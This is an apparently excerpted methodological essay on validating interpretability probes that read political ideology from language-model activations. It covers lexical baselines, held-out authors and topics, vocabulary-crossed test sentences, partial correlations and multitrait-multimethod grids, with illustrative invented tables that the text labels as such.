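When a probe is applied to political text rather than a politician's name, facts that the model remembers about politicians matter less, but the probe can still rely on topic and vocabulary. Democrats and Republicans in Congress talk about different subjects and use different words for the same subject. A probe could therefore predict an author's party from terms like "border" or "voting rights" without measuring the author's ideology. Tam's study of tweets, *The Amplifying Mirror*, is a good test case because its probe is accurate and the paper describes the results layer by layer.

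### What the tweet probe found

The tweets come from a public dataset covering September 2016 to February 2023, which lists each tweet's text, date, author and party. Tam ran all 190,491 tweets through Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, recorded the residual stream at the last token of each, and fitted a probe at every layer. Under five-fold cross-validation, the AUC ranged from 0.53 to 0.70 in layers 0 to 4 and from 0.67 to 0.89 in layers 5 to 13. It rose above 0.92 at layer 14 and was 0.935 at layer 18 and about 0.945 at the last layer.

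From layer 14 onward, probes fitted on different folds also pointed in nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities of about 0.90 or more. This is some evidence that the direction is stable, though any two of the five training sets share three quarters of their tweets.

Tam compares the probe with two weaker results, the difference of averages (0.715) and the model's own answers (64.4% correct). Neither shows how well the labels could be predicted from vocabulary alone. The difference of averages uses the same activations as the probe, and the model answered without seeing any labelled tweets, whereas each probe was trained on about 152,000.

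A word-count classifier trained on labelled examples can predict a person's party about as well as this model does when asked directly. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, asked the same Llama model to guess the party of Debate.org users from their arguments. It scored 0.619 on a measure where random guessing gives 0.5, and a word-count classifier trained on other arguments from the site scored 0.615. The model did better than the classifier in debates about politics (0.681 against 0.623) and slightly worse on other subjects (0.595 against 0.612).

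Tam also tried to find out what the direction consists of by using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary, here at most 64 of 32,768. Each entry, called a feature, is interpreted from the texts that activate it most strongly.

A probe fitted to these features at layer 18 reached an AUC of 0.911, so the features keep most of the partisan signal. Tam recognises political content in five of the ten features with the largest weights. One responds to attacks on the administration over the tax authority, immigration enforcement, censorship and energy, and its top thirty tweets are all Republican. Another responds to voting rights and the defence of democracy, and its top thirty are all Democratic. A less useful feature responds to heated rhetoric from either party, and its top thirty split 16 to 14 between the parties.

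Tam argues that the five features look more like talking points than low-level word statistics. That is fair, but a talking point is largely a topic and the words usually used to discuss it. Democrats tweet about voting rights more often than Republicans do, so if a feature detected only that subject, the thirty tweets that activate it most could also all be Democratic. It would be more informative to test the feature on a Republican tweet opposing a voting rights bill.

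### Why the early layers do not test vocabulary

Tam suggests that the early layers score near chance because they capture little beyond surface word cues, and that an abstract political representation forms later. But the probe reads only the last token of a tweet, and at the start of the network that position contains almost nothing about the other words. The low early scores are therefore weak evidence that words alone are not enough to identify ideology.

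Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, uses the usual numbering, in which layer 0 is the embedding, before any attention head or MLP block has acted. A tweet about abortion rights that ends in a full stop therefore has the same layer-0 activation as a tweet about border security that ends in a full stop. A probe there can learn only whether the two parties end their tweets with different tokens, and an AUC of 0.53 suggests that they mostly do not. (Some software calls the output of the first layer "layer 0". In that case, attention has had one chance to bring in other words.)

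Attention heads bring in the other words over several layers, so the AUC would rise with depth even if the heads only collected partisan words. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, a 2025 study of political probes on Llama 3 8B, found that accuracy began to improve markedly at the fifth layer, and the same explanation could apply to that result.

Braun used probes to look for signs that a model had seen a test during training, and compared them with probes that could rely only on superficial differences between two sets of texts. The accuracy of the comparison probes varied by up to 29.1 percentage points across layers, so surface differences alone can produce large changes like this. A probe that scores well in late layers may still be relying on vocabulary, since *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that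 words may continue to influence activations even where a linear probe has more trouble identifying them.

A fairer test at layer 0 would average the embeddings of all the tokens in a tweet and fit the probe to the average. Its reading would be

reading = b + Σ f_w (θ·e_w)

where f_w is the share of the tweet's tokens that are word w, e_w is that word's embedding, θ is the vector of probe weights, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Each word has a fixed weight, θ·e_w, wherever it appears, so this probe is a word-count classifier. If it scored 0.90 on the tweets, most of the apparent growth from 0.53 to 0.935 would reflect words arriving at the last token. If it scored 0.65, Tam's explanation would look much better.

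### Training a lexical baseline

The more common lexical baseline ignores the model completely. It counts the words in each text, often along with pairs of neighbouring words, and gives less weight to terms that appear everywhere. The usual weighting, called TF-IDF, is

weight of a term in a text = count in the text × log(N / n)

where N is the number of texts and n is the number that contain the term. In 1,000 tweets, if "the" appears in 950 and "border" in 50, one use of "the" gets a weight of 0.05 and one use of "border" gets 3.0. A logistic regression then learns how strongly each term indicates one party or the other.

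*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it beats the strongest baseline. It reports this margin in percentage points for all its probes. The baselines include TF-IDF and classifiers that use only features such as the text's length, its number of capitalised words and its subject area. For tweets, one could add the number of hashtags and links.

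The baseline needs the same training texts, labels and test texts as the probe, as in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026). A baseline with less training data makes the probe look better than it is. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a word-count classifier for toxic comments had an AUC of 0.836 with 500 labelled examples and 0.904 with about 5,000.

Probes sometimes predict worse than a baseline that uses only the words in the text. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) fitted probes to predict how strong the evidence behind a medical claim was. Across 22 models, the probes' median AUC was 0.718, far above the 0.448 from shuffled labels, but a TF-IDF baseline reached 0.789. Comparing the probes only with shuffled labels would not have shown that the words alone predicted better. In every model,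 combining the activations with the TF-IDF score gave worse predictions than TF-IDF alone.

In other cases, a probe outperforms a word-count classifier on average but not in every category. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* used probes to identify the kind of reasoning step a model was writing. The probes beat the word-count classifiers on average in all three models, but did slightly worse on steps that break a problem into parts, which tend to use stock phrases. A political probe may similarly be much more accurate than a word-count classifier on taxes but no better on abortion, where "pro-life" and "pro-choice" reveal the writer's position, so the comparison is worth reporting by topic.

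Tam does not report a lexical baseline, and results from other political texts vary too much to predict how well one would do. In *Read My Lips*, Sapiro-Gheiler (2018) classified US senators by party from word counts in their speeches, and one standard method reached 90% accuracy. But that study used everything a senator said during a two-year Congress, and a tweet contains at most a few dozen words. The Debate.org arguments are closer in length to tweets, and word counts did poorly on them, though ordinary users wrote them rather than politicians with press offices. The baseline would be easy to run, since a word-count classifier needs far less computing than Tam used to collect 6.6 terabytes of activations.

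If the baseline scored 0.93 on the tweets, the probe's AUC would not be evidence that it measures anything beyond vocabulary. If the baseline scored 0.80, the activations would contain information that word counts lack, but that information might not be ideology. For example, the model can use word order to distinguish "not a tax cut for the rich" from "a tax cut, not for the rich". It can also use what it learned in training to treat a rare hashtag and a common phrase as similar in meaning, whereas the baseline has to learn each term from the labelled tweets.

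Lee and colleagues give some reason to expect models to use more than word frequencies. They asked GPT-4o how confident it was in each guess about a person's party, then averaged its confidence over all the texts containing a given word. Some words with high average confidence were far more common on one side, such as "Taylor Swift" among Democrats on Reddit, but others, such as "abortion" and "minimum wage", were about equally common in both parties.

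Lee and colleagues infer that the model relies on the context in which words such as "abortion" appear. This is plausible, since the word alone cannot identify the writer's party if both sides use it equally. However, the context can be nearby words rather than the argument. A text with "abortion" and "unborn" is probably by a Republican, and a classifier that only counts words could learn this too.

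### Holding out authors, topics and periods

Tam does not report keeping all of each author's tweets in either the training set or the test set, so the probe may also have scored higher by recognising authors. Members of Congress repeat their slogans, name their home towns and tag the same colleagues, and most of them probably contributed hundreds of tweets.

In *We Can Detect Your Bias*, Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues (2020) collected 34,737 news articles that AllSides had rated individually as left, centre or right. Only 3.1% had a different rating from their outlet. A classifier could therefore be right about 97% of the time by recognising each article's outlet and predicting that outlet's rating, without detecting ideology in the text.

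To measure how a classifier's performance depends on having seen the test outlets in training, Baly and colleagues set aside 1,200 test articles from 12 outlets and prepared two training sets, one with other articles from those outlets and one without. They also removed the names of authors and outlets from the text. *Learning Unbiased News Article Representations* (2023) reports that a classifier's score fell from 0.749 with a random split to 0.516 on outlets that were not in the training data.

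For the tweets, all of a politician's tweets would go in the same one of the five folds, and each fold would have a similar number of politicians from each party. The dataset already includes the handles needed for this split. Removing handles, names and places from the text would be a useful extra check. The lexical baseline needs the same split because it can also identify authors.

In *Analysing Austrian Parliamentary Speeches by Predicting Party Affiliations*, Sulollari, Karan and Roth (2026) split their data by speaker. Their main classifier, the language model BERT trained further on the speeches, identified the party of 88.6% of speakers after they combined the predictions for each person's speeches and excluded the tenth of members who spoke least. A word-count classifier scored 0.72 to 0.87 for the four largest parties, compared with 0.85 to 0.90 for BERT. Party can therefore be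 predicted for speakers outside the training data, and largely from vocabulary.

The word-count classifier's mistakes show why its success is not evidence that it measures ideology. It could assign a social democrat's speech in favour of immigration to a right-wing party, because the right talked about immigration more. The classifier had learned which party raises the subject, and a probe with a high AUC could have learned the same thing.

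Holding out topics tests whether a probe relies on the subject of a tweet. One trains the probe on tweets about every subject except guns, tests it on tweets about guns, and repeats this for each subject. The probe then can't score well just by associating voting rights with Democrats. In Tayebi Arasteh's study of medical claims, the median AUC fell from 0.718 to 0.580 on topics missing from the training data. It ranged from 0.387 for excessive alcohol use to 1.000 for cardiovascular disease, and Tayebi Arasteh attributes the highest scores to topics where the source of a claim revealed its grade. Results for individual topics are therefore worth checking before they are averaged.

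Balancing the dataset is another way to reduce the influence of topic. A researcher could keep equal numbers of Republican and Democratic tweets on each subject, such as voting rights, so that the subject alone doesn't predict party. Tayebi Arasteh used this approach to separate the strength of evidence from truth. In the original data, a direction fitted to evidence strength also predicted whether a claim was true, with an AUC of 0.842. After balancing, the AUC fell to 0.504, about chance level.

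Balancing a dataset on one feature does not remove other clues to the label. In Tayebi Arasteh's balanced data, nearly all the weak claims came from one source and the strong claims from others, which probably explains why a probe could identify a claim's grade almost perfectly. Similarly, even if tweets are balanced by topic, the two parties may discuss different parts of it. When writing about elections, for example, Republicans may focus on fraud and Democrats on access to the polls.

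Subtracting each topic's average activation from the activations of its tweets could also show whether variation between topics makes the difference of averages perform worse than the fitted probe. If so, recomputing the difference after the subtraction should bring its performance much closer to the fitted probe's. If the gap stays the same, Tam's view that partisanship takes up several dimensions becomes more plausible.

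Time matters because a party's language changes. Sapiro-Gheiler trained each classifier on speeches from a single Congress and found that accuracy fell on speeches from four or more years earlier or later. Some classifiers did worse than guessing, and Sapiro-Gheiler suggests one possible reason is that words once typical of one party had become typical of the other. Accuracy on neighbouring Congresses was sometimes higher than on held-out speeches from the same Congress. Sapiro-Gheiler attributes this to senators who served in both, so a split by period should also put different speakers in the training and test sets.

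Tam's dataset is well suited to such a test because the presidency changed hands in January 2021. A probe could be trained on tweets from the Trump years and tested on tweets from the Biden years. If it had learned that attacks on the administration are Democratic, it would assign many of the later tweets to the wrong party. This is a concern because Tam's feature for attacks on the administration has thirty Republican tweets. Sulollari and colleagues found a related pattern in Austria, where parties that governed together came to sound more alike and opposition parties came to sound less like them.

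The Austrian politicians who changed parties usually started to sound like their new party only after joining it, which also suggests that speech can reflect membership more than conviction. This evidence is not conclusive, because many of them joined newly founded parties that may not yet have had a recognisable style. But if a politician's beliefs changed before the move, the classifier did not detect this.

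### Crossing position with vocabulary

Holding out authors, topics and periods makes shortcuts less useful, but Democrats in the test set still use Democratic vocabulary. Separating position from vocabulary requires texts that argue one party's position in the other party's vocabulary. The table gives an example for immigration, with invented readings on the scale of Tam's probe.

| | Liberal vocabulary | Conservative vocabulary |
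|---|---|---|
| Liberal position | Undocumented immigrants who have worked here for years should be allowed to stay (−0.09) | Illegal aliens who have worked here for years should be allowed to stay (0.03) |
| Conservative position | Undocumented immigrants should have to leave, even if they have worked here for years (−0.05) | Illegal aliens should have to leave, even if they have worked here for years (0.08) |

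Changing the position but keeping the vocabulary moves the reading by 0.045 on average (0.04 in one column and 0.05 in the other). Changing the vocabulary but keeping the position moves it by 0.125 on average (0.12 and 0.13). The Democratic tweets in Tam's data averaged −0.086, which is 0.166 below the Republican average. The probe in this example would therefore mostly measure vocabulary, since swapping two words would move the reading by about three quarters of the difference between the parties, and reversing the policy would move it by about a quarter.

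A real test would need many such sets on many topics. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) is a useful template, though it tested models' answers and not their activations. It put the same policy questions to ten models in two versions, one using terms such as "undocumented migrants" and the other using terms such as "illegal immigrants". Changing the terms reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for open-weight models and 4.2% for closed ones. If wording can change the answer this often, it is reasonable to expect it to change the activations too.

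Macmillan-Scott and colleagues acknowledge that such terms are not exact synonyms. "Illegal" draws attention to a broken law, so a sentence that uses it to defend a right to stay may be slightly less liberal. Researchers can check this by asking people to rate the political position of each sentence before running the probe. They can also rewrite a whole argument in the other side's vocabulary. For example, an argument for a carbon tax could say "let the free market cut emissions, and return every dollar to hardworking taxpayers", which supports a liberal policy in mostly conservative language.

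How much a probe should respond to vocabulary depends on what it is claimed to measure. A probe for the position a text takes should hardly respond to "illegal aliens". But if the claim is about the author's general ideology, the phrase is useful evidence, since people who use it are probably more conservative on other issues too. Tam's labels describe authors, so some response to vocabulary would be legitimate. The probe must still respond substantially to position before it makes sense to call its direction ideological.

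Researchers can find difficult test sentences by scoring all the candidates with the lexical baseline and keeping those it gets wrong, before looking at the probe's readings. They can also run the probe on individual words to find those that shift its reading most. *Persona Perspectives* (2026) did something similar with a different direction, placing 9,493 common words on a liberal–conservative axis inside Llama 3.1 8B.

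In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) tested probes on deliberately misleading wording outside politics. Their probes predicted what a request would require of an AI system, such as looking something up or changing a record. One misleading request stated that a report titled "Current Stock" listed 44 cables, then asked how many it listed. The title suggests that the system needs to check live inventory, but the request already contains the answer.

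| Share of requests with all three labels correct | Ordinary wording | Misleading wording |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Llama 3.1 8B | 94.0% | 60.5% |
| Word counts | 83.3% | 38.6% |
| Sentence embeddings | 84.1% | 37.3% |

The probe's lead over word counts grew from about 11 points to 22, which is good evidence that it used more than vocabulary. But the probe also lost a third of its accuracy, so it probably relied partly on vocabulary. The sentence embeddings, which come from a separate model trained to summarise the meaning of a text, did no better than word counts. A similar result for a political probe would support the claim that the activations contain information about political position, but it would also show that the probe's accuracy on ordinary tweets is partly due to wording.

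Researchers can also test a probe on existing texts when they can't write new ones. Baly and colleagues trained their classifier on triplets of articles: a starting article, a second with the same leaning from a different outlet, and a third with a different leaning from the same outlet as the first. A similar comparison can be made with tweets. A probe that measures position should give similar readings for tweets by a Democrat and a Republican who both oppose a trade deal, and different readings for tweets by two Republicans who disagree about it. Such cases are rare, but 190,491 tweets should contain some.

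### Adjusting for words with a partial correlation

With graded outside scores, researchers can estimate how much agreement remains after accounting for vocabulary. They need three correlations, between the probe and the scale (r_ps), between a lexical score and the scale (r_ws), and between the probe and the lexical score (r_pw). The partial correlation is

r = (r_ps − r_pw × r_ws) / √((1 − r_pw²)(1 − r_ws²))

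Suppose the probe correlates with the scale at 0.80, the lexical score correlates with the scale at 0.75, and the probe and lexical score correlate with each other at 0.85. The partial correlation between the probe and the scale, controlling for the lexical score, is then (0.80 − 0.85 × 0.75) / √((1 − 0.85²)(1 − 0.75²)), or about 0.47. It describes how well the probe predicts the scale among texts with the same lexical score.

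Despite a partial correlation of 0.47, the probe adds a modest amount to what the lexical score predicts. The lexical score alone accounts for 56% of the variation in the scale (r = 0.75), and adding the probe raises this to 66% (r = 0.81).

The result also depends on how well the lexical score measures vocabulary. Suppose the probe responds only to vocabulary. Its readings correlate at 0.95 with a perfect measure of the partisan vocabulary in each text, and the outside scale correlates with that measure at 0.84. If the lexical score is a noisy version of that measure, with a reliability of 0.80, the correlations are the same as before: 0.80 between the probe and the outside scale, 0.75 between the lexical score and the outside scale, and 0.85 between the probe and the lexical score. The partial correlation between the probe and the outside scale, controlling for the lexical score, is again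 0.47, even though the probe measures only vocabulary.

The study of medical claims shows the same problem in real data. After Tayebi Arasteh controlled for a claim's length, its hedging words and how common its words were, the probe's rank correlation with the grade was 0.379, about the same as without any adjustment. Controlling for the TF-IDF score reduced it to 0.114. With only the cruder controls, the probe would have seemed to measure much more than vocabulary.

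The estimated correction for surface features can also be unstable. When Braun recalculated such a correction with different random splits of the texts, it varied 1.30 to 1.56 times as much as the significance test allowed for. Accounting for this extra variation raised the p-value of the study's only significant result from 0.0075 to 0.0745. A political study should refit its lexical baseline on several splits and report how much the partial correlation changes.

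An analysis can also adjust too much for vocabulary, because word choice is one of the main ways people express ideology. Someone who says "death tax" instead of "estate tax" is usually making a political point. The probe has access to the author's views only through the text, so a lexical score that captured every ideological word choice could reduce the partial correlation to almost nothing, even for a good measure of ideology. A low partial correlation shows that the probe adds little to a word count, which weakens claims about abstract representations, but it does not show that the probe measures something other than ideology.

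Whether to adjust for a variable depends on its causal role. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (Chatterjee, 2026) studies how a news article's tone towards a topic affects the political label that readers and models give the article. Chatterjee treats the presence of a topic as a confounder and adjusts for it, because it influences both the tone and the label. But tone towards one topic can also affect tone towards others in the same article, and through them the label. Chatterjee estimates this indirect effect separately, because adjusting for tone towards the other topics would remove part of the effect under study.

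By this reasoning, adjusting for topic is safer than adjusting for word choice within a topic, because an author's ideology affects the probe's reading partly through word choice. But politicians also show their priorities by what they choose to discuss, and the Manifesto Project's left–right score relies on this. A study that adjusts for topic therefore measures how authors differ on the same subject, and will miss ideological differences in choice of subject, such as one side talking about crime and the other about poverty.

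## Testing the probe on a second measure and against related concepts

Controls for names, topics and vocabulary remove only the shortcuts a researcher has thought of. Testing the probe on a second outside measure can also expose unsuspected shortcuts, as long as the two measures have different weaknesses. For example, DW-NOMINATE places some outspoken progressives too close to the centre. If a probe learned this error from half of the lawmakers, the error would improve its score on the other half, but not on a scale built from readers' opinions of newspapers.

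The standard account of such tests comes from a psychology paper, *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959). It describes reliability as agreement between two very similar ways of measuring the same thing, and validity as agreement between two very different ways, with many tests falling somewhere in between. Predicting the voting scores of held-out lawmakers is closer to a test of reliability, because the lawmakers are new but the scoring method is the same. Agreement between the probe's predictions and a scale made in another way is evidence of convergent validity.

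The probe's weights have to stay fixed in the second test, so that a single direction has to produce both rankings. If a researcher refits the probe to the new scale, the weights adapt to whatever predicts that scale, and a good score shows only that the activations contain some information about each scale.

### News outlets and foreign parties

Kim and colleagues ran such a test on 400 popular American news outlets that Ad Fontes Media rates from left to right. Each prompt asked for a statement from a news source in the United States and began the answer with the outlet's name and "reported that". The researchers took the 32 heads that best predicted lawmakers' voting scores, kept their weights and averaged their readings. The Spearman correlation with the Ad Fontes ratings was 0.798 in Llama 2, 0.764 in Mistral and 0.720 in Vicuna. (An appendix gives 0.765 for Llama 2.)

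Luck in choosing heads cannot explain these figures, because the outlets were not used to choose them. A memorised table of voting scores cannot explain them either, since news outlets do not vote. The probe could still be a fairly crude measure. As with party membership among lawmakers, sorting the outlets into the correct halves would be enough to produce a correlation of 0.75. Reporting the correlation separately for left-leaning and right-leaning outlets would show how much finer the probe's ranking is than that two-way split.

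The score on lawmakers also did not reliably predict the score on outlets. Vicuna did best of the three models on lawmakers (0.885) and worst on outlets. With only three models, that could be chance, but it is a reason for caution in choosing a probe by its fit to the lawmaker scale.

In an appendix, Kim and colleagues applied the Llama 2 probe to 411 parties outside the United States and compared its readings with scores from the Manifesto Project. The prompts named the party and its country and asked for a statement by one of its lawmakers. The correlation was 0.531 overall. It was 0.920 in New Zealand, 0.916 in Australia, 0.883 in Canada and 0.845 in the United Kingdom, but weaker in other countries and negative in some.

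Each national figure is based on only a few parties. The Manifesto Project covers more than 50 countries, which works out to about eight parties per country at most. Even if the true correlation were 0.5 everywhere, roughly one in nine countries with eight parties would show a negative correlation by chance. A few negative results are therefore weak evidence that the probe reverses left and right in those countries. The four high figures are harder to explain by chance, since they all come from English-speaking countries.

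The overall correlation has a different problem, because it pools parties from many countries. If the probe scores every party in one country as further right than every party in another, the overall correlation can be low even when the order within each country is correct. Averaging the national correlations would avoid this.

### What the two tests still share

Both tests rely on names. Language models' training data contains many descriptions of Fox News as conservative, just as it does for senators, and probably includes the published ratings of outlets too. Some party names also indicate the party's ideology. A model could place the Conservative Party to the right of the Labour Party without any knowledge of British politics, which may partly explain why the probe did so well in English-speaking countries. A baseline that uses only the words in each party's name would show how well those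 words predict the party's position. Nourji's character-reversal prompt, which removes the political context from lawmakers' names, would also be worth trying on outlets.

Associations with the American parties could also explain why the probe works on both lawmakers and outlets. A direction that tracks how closely the model associates a name with Republicans would rank lawmakers well, and outlets too, since most have a reputation for favouring one party. It would probably work for countries whose parties Americans often compare with their own, and fail where the comparison doesn't hold. This explanation fits the results about as well as a general left–right direction does. Testing the probe on outlets with unusual loyalties, such as conservative magazines that oppose Donald Trump or socialist ones that attack the Democrats, could distinguish the two explanations.

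Changing the kind of input while keeping the same outside measure is a weaker test. Zhang (2026), in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, used text prompts to fit a probe to lawmakers' voting scores in Qwen3-VL, a model that processes both text and images, then applied the probe to pictures. Across 550 official portraits of members of Congress, the probe's average reading correlated with the member's voting score at 0.54. For pictures members posted on Twitter, the correlation was 0.58 after averaging the readings over each member's pictures.

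The direction clearly responds to images, but the people and their scores are the same as before. Zhang acknowledges that the model may recognise some of the faces. Portraits also show a member's sex and race, which alone could produce a correlation of about 0.36. Zhang argues that the probe's success in so many settings suggests that the models have merged identity, party and ideology into one direction. If so, the direction cannot distinguish between the three. As a better test, Zhang proposes fitting a probe to party manifestos and checking whether it can identify the party of American politicians from their names, speeches or portraits.

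### The European Parliament

Nourji fitted new probes to the left–right scores of the 695 members of the 1999–2004 European Parliament instead of transferring the American probes. The prompts followed the American pattern but used the phrase "a politician in the European Parliament" and the year 1999.

| | Llama 2 | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best head, US Congress 2019–21 | 0.854 | 0.881 | 0.833 |
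| Best head, European Parliament | 0.415 | 0.667 | 0.458 |
| Drop from fitted to held-out members, US | 0.023 | 0.010 | 0.019 |
| Drop from fitted to held-out members, Europe | 0.133 | 0.075 | 0.169 |
| Correlation between the two rankings of heads | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.88 |

With this many members, the best of 1,024 heads would score only about 0.12 by chance, so the activations contain some information about European ideology. American Congresses from the same years scored 0.798 to 0.874, so the age of the data is not the main reason for the lower scores. Nourji suggests that English text mentions these politicians less often, and that the European left–right scale may not match the American one. Llama 3.1's lead could come from its training in many languages, but Qwen 2.5 had similarly broad training and scored much lower.

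European names, unlike American ones, also often reveal a member's nationality, and national delegations can differ in their average politics. A probe that recognised only nationality could therefore score above chance, so the correlation needs to hold among members from the same country. Nourji recommends analysing countries separately, though mainly to check whether a few well-covered countries produce the result.

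Nourji also compared the rankings of heads for the two legislatures. The rankings correlated at 0.85 to 0.92, while the correlations with shuffled labels stayed below 0.25. Nourji interprets the similarity as a sign of a partly shared structure for political ideology.

Similar rankings of heads do not show that the directions are the same, because a head's score measures only how well some direction inside it predicts ideology. For example, a head's activation might have just two numbers, one that tracks ideology among Americans and another that tracks it among Europeans. The head would rank first on both lists, but the two directions would be perpendicular, and a probe trained on the Americans could rank the Europeans no better than chance.

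Some heads may carry a lot of information about whichever person the prompt names, including their age and home region, and so would rank highly for many properties. One could check this by fitting probes for year of birth on the same prompts. If the resulting ranking of heads also correlated with the political rankings at 0.85 or more, the similarity between Congress and the European Parliament would not be evidence of a shared political structure.

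Comparing the weights of the two probes is not a reliable alternative. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the readings correlate at

r = θ₁ᵀΣθ₂ / √(θ₁ᵀΣθ₁ × θ₂ᵀΣθ₂)

while the cosine between the directions leaves out Σ. For example, let an activation have two uncorrelated numbers with standard deviations of 10 and 1, and let the weights be (1, 3) and (1, −3). The cosine is −0.8, which suggests nearly opposite directions. But the first number dominates both readings, so they correlate at 0.83.

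A better test is to apply the American probe to the Europeans without refitting, and the European probe to the Americans. Nourji's existing activations would be enough. In Llama 3.1, a probe fitted to the Europeans reaches 0.667 on them. If the American probe reached 0.6 on the Europeans, one direction would capture most of what a probe can read in both legislatures, whereas a score of 0.1 would mean that the matching lists of heads had been misleading.

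*Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer to testing a single direction, though across languages rather than political systems. The researchers added vectors derived from English texts to the models' activations, which also shifted the models' political answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French. This is evidence that the vectors do not depend entirely on English words, although the models gave unusable answers more often in those four languages.

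### A partisan axis built with few labels

Ameen and Healey (2026), in *Quantifying Political Partisanship for Cross-Platform Analyses*, come close to finding a partisan direction without fitting weights to labels. They collected about 1.3 million posts from Bluesky, where most users lean left, and Truth Social, where most lean right. They used a sentence-embedding model to turn each post into 128 numbers, kept the 104 principal directions that accounted for 95% of the variation, and sorted the posts into 36 clusters.

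They then labelled each cluster by the average AllSides rating of the news outlets that its posts linked to. They picked four pairs, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning cluster that were otherwise as similar as possible. The partisan axis is the average of the four differences between the clusters' centres. This makes it a difference of averages rather than a principal direction, although, as with a principal direction, nobody fitted weights to the labels of individual posts. The AllSides ratings determined which clusters to subtract.

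To test the axis, Ameen and Healey scored posts from outside the chosen clusters that linked to a rated outlet. The scores correlated with the outlets' ratings at 0.365 on Bluesky and Truth Social, and at 0.193 on X, which they had not used to build the axis. Both correlations are weak, and the scores account for about 13% and 4% of the variation in the ratings. This may be partly because people also link to articles they want to attack, so a link is a poor guide to the writer's views.

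The correlation of 0.365 could come entirely from differences between the two platforms. The outlets cited on Bluesky had an average rating of −1.34, with a standard deviation of 0.83, and those cited on Truth Social averaged 1.25, with a standard deviation of 0.95. Given these figures, a detector that only told the platforms apart would correlate with the ratings at about 0.82, so an axis that picked up a little of each platform's typical style could easily reach 0.365. The correlation on X is lower but is better evidence, because all of those posts come from one platform.

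Ameen and Healey also built an axis from each of the 630 possible pairs of clusters. Their own axis beat all of these on Bluesky and Truth Social and nearly all of them on X, so an arbitrary pair of clusters would not have done as well. However, averaging may explain some of the lead, because their axis averages four pairs and each of the others uses only one. A fairer comparison would use random sets of four left–right pairs. The test is also not fully independent, since they used AllSides ratings both to label the clusters and to score the results.

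The axis may measure hostility to Democratic politicians as well as ideology. Bluesky posts mentioning Joe Biden scored near zero or slightly to the right in the summer of 2024, and furthest to the right in September. Ameen and Healey connect this to fading enthusiasm for Biden on the left, but a left-wing user who criticises Biden has not become more conservative. More agreement with AllSides would not rule out that the axis partly measures hostility, because right-leaning outlets are also hostile to Democratic politicians.

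### The grid of traits and methods

Campbell and Fiske argue that a good measure must also differ from measures of other concepts, a property called discriminant validity. Their example is a test of social intelligence that the psychologist R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936. Three parts of the test correlated with each other at only 0.23 to 0.31, but they correlated with parts of a mental alertness test at 0.29 to 0.48. There was therefore little reason to think the test measured a separate ability.

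They recommend measuring at least two concepts, or traits, by at least two methods and putting all the correlations in one grid. For a political probe, the concepts could be ideology and sentiment (how positive a text sounds). Suppose people rate 300 texts for both, and researchers fit a probe for each concept in two language models, A and B. The numbers are invented, and those in parentheses are reliabilities.

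| Model A (passes) | Ideology probe | Sentiment probe | Ideology, people | Sentiment, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideology probe | (0.90) | | | |
| Sentiment probe | 0.30 | (0.90) | | |
| Ideology, people | **0.70** | 0.15 | (0.85) | |
| Sentiment, people | 0.15 | **0.65** | 0.20 | (0.85) |

| Model B (fails) | Ideology probe | Sentiment probe | Ideology, people | Sentiment, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
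| Ideology probe | (0.90) | | | |
| Sentiment probe | 0.85 | (0.90) | | |
| Ideology, people | **0.70** | 0.72 | (0.85) | |
| Sentiment, people | 0.60 | **0.65** | 0.20 | (0.85) |

The bold figures are correlations between a probe and people's ratings of the same concept. Campbell and Fiske require these to be well above zero, which they are in both models. They should also be higher than the correlations between different concepts measured by different methods, which are only 0.15 in model A. A stricter requirement is that the bold figures exceed the correlations between different concepts measured by the same method, which are 0.30 for the probes and 0.20 for the people. Finally, the concepts should correlate in the same pattern whichever method is used, but testing this properly takes at least three concepts.

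Model B has the same 0.70 for ideology, so the two models' ideology probes would look equally good if a study reported only this figure. But model B's sentiment probe predicts people's ideology ratings slightly better than its ideology probe does. Model B's two probes also correlate at 0.85, almost as highly as their reliabilities allow, although people see little connection between ideology and sentiment in the same texts. Both probes have probably learned much the same mixture of ideology and sentiment.

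Real grids often fail, as in data from 1934 in which schoolchildren rated each other's courtesy, honesty, poise and drive. Their ratings of different traits correlated with each other at 0.63 to 0.78, but their ratings of each trait correlated with a word-association test of that trait at only 0.10 to 0.16. The ratings seem to have reflected a general impression of each classmate more than any particular trait.

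Probes can fail in a similar way. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, fitted probes for four states (wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity) in eight models and asked the models to rate each state from 0 to 9. The probes had passed earlier checks; for example, they nearly always gave higher readings to a reply when the model was told to sound happy, interested and so on. Yet a rating matched its own probe better than the other three in only 9 of 32 cases, where guessing would give 8. On a finer measure that uses the strength of each association, the ratings did match their own probes better than chance would predict. The probes' directions were only partly similar, with a median absolute cosine of 0.26, so near-identical probes do not explain the failure. These results don't show whether the ratings or the probes are more at fault.

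The methods do not have to be completely independent. If two methods share a bias, all the correlations between them tend to rise, but researchers can still check whether the correlations for the same concept are higher than the rest. Noise is harder to deal with, because a very unreliable measure of sentiment will correlate weakly with everything and make any ideology probe look distinct from sentiment. Marsh et al. extend the grid with latent correlations, which estimate how strongly the underlying concepts are related once measurement error is removed.

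Campbell and Fiske complain that most studies report only part of the grid, such as one concept measured in two ways. The tests on news outlets and foreign parties are partial in the same way. AI researchers have started to use more of the grid in other work. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies it to 56 tests of AI systems to check whether tests of the same ability rank models more similarly than tests of different abilities do.

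### Choosing the rival concepts

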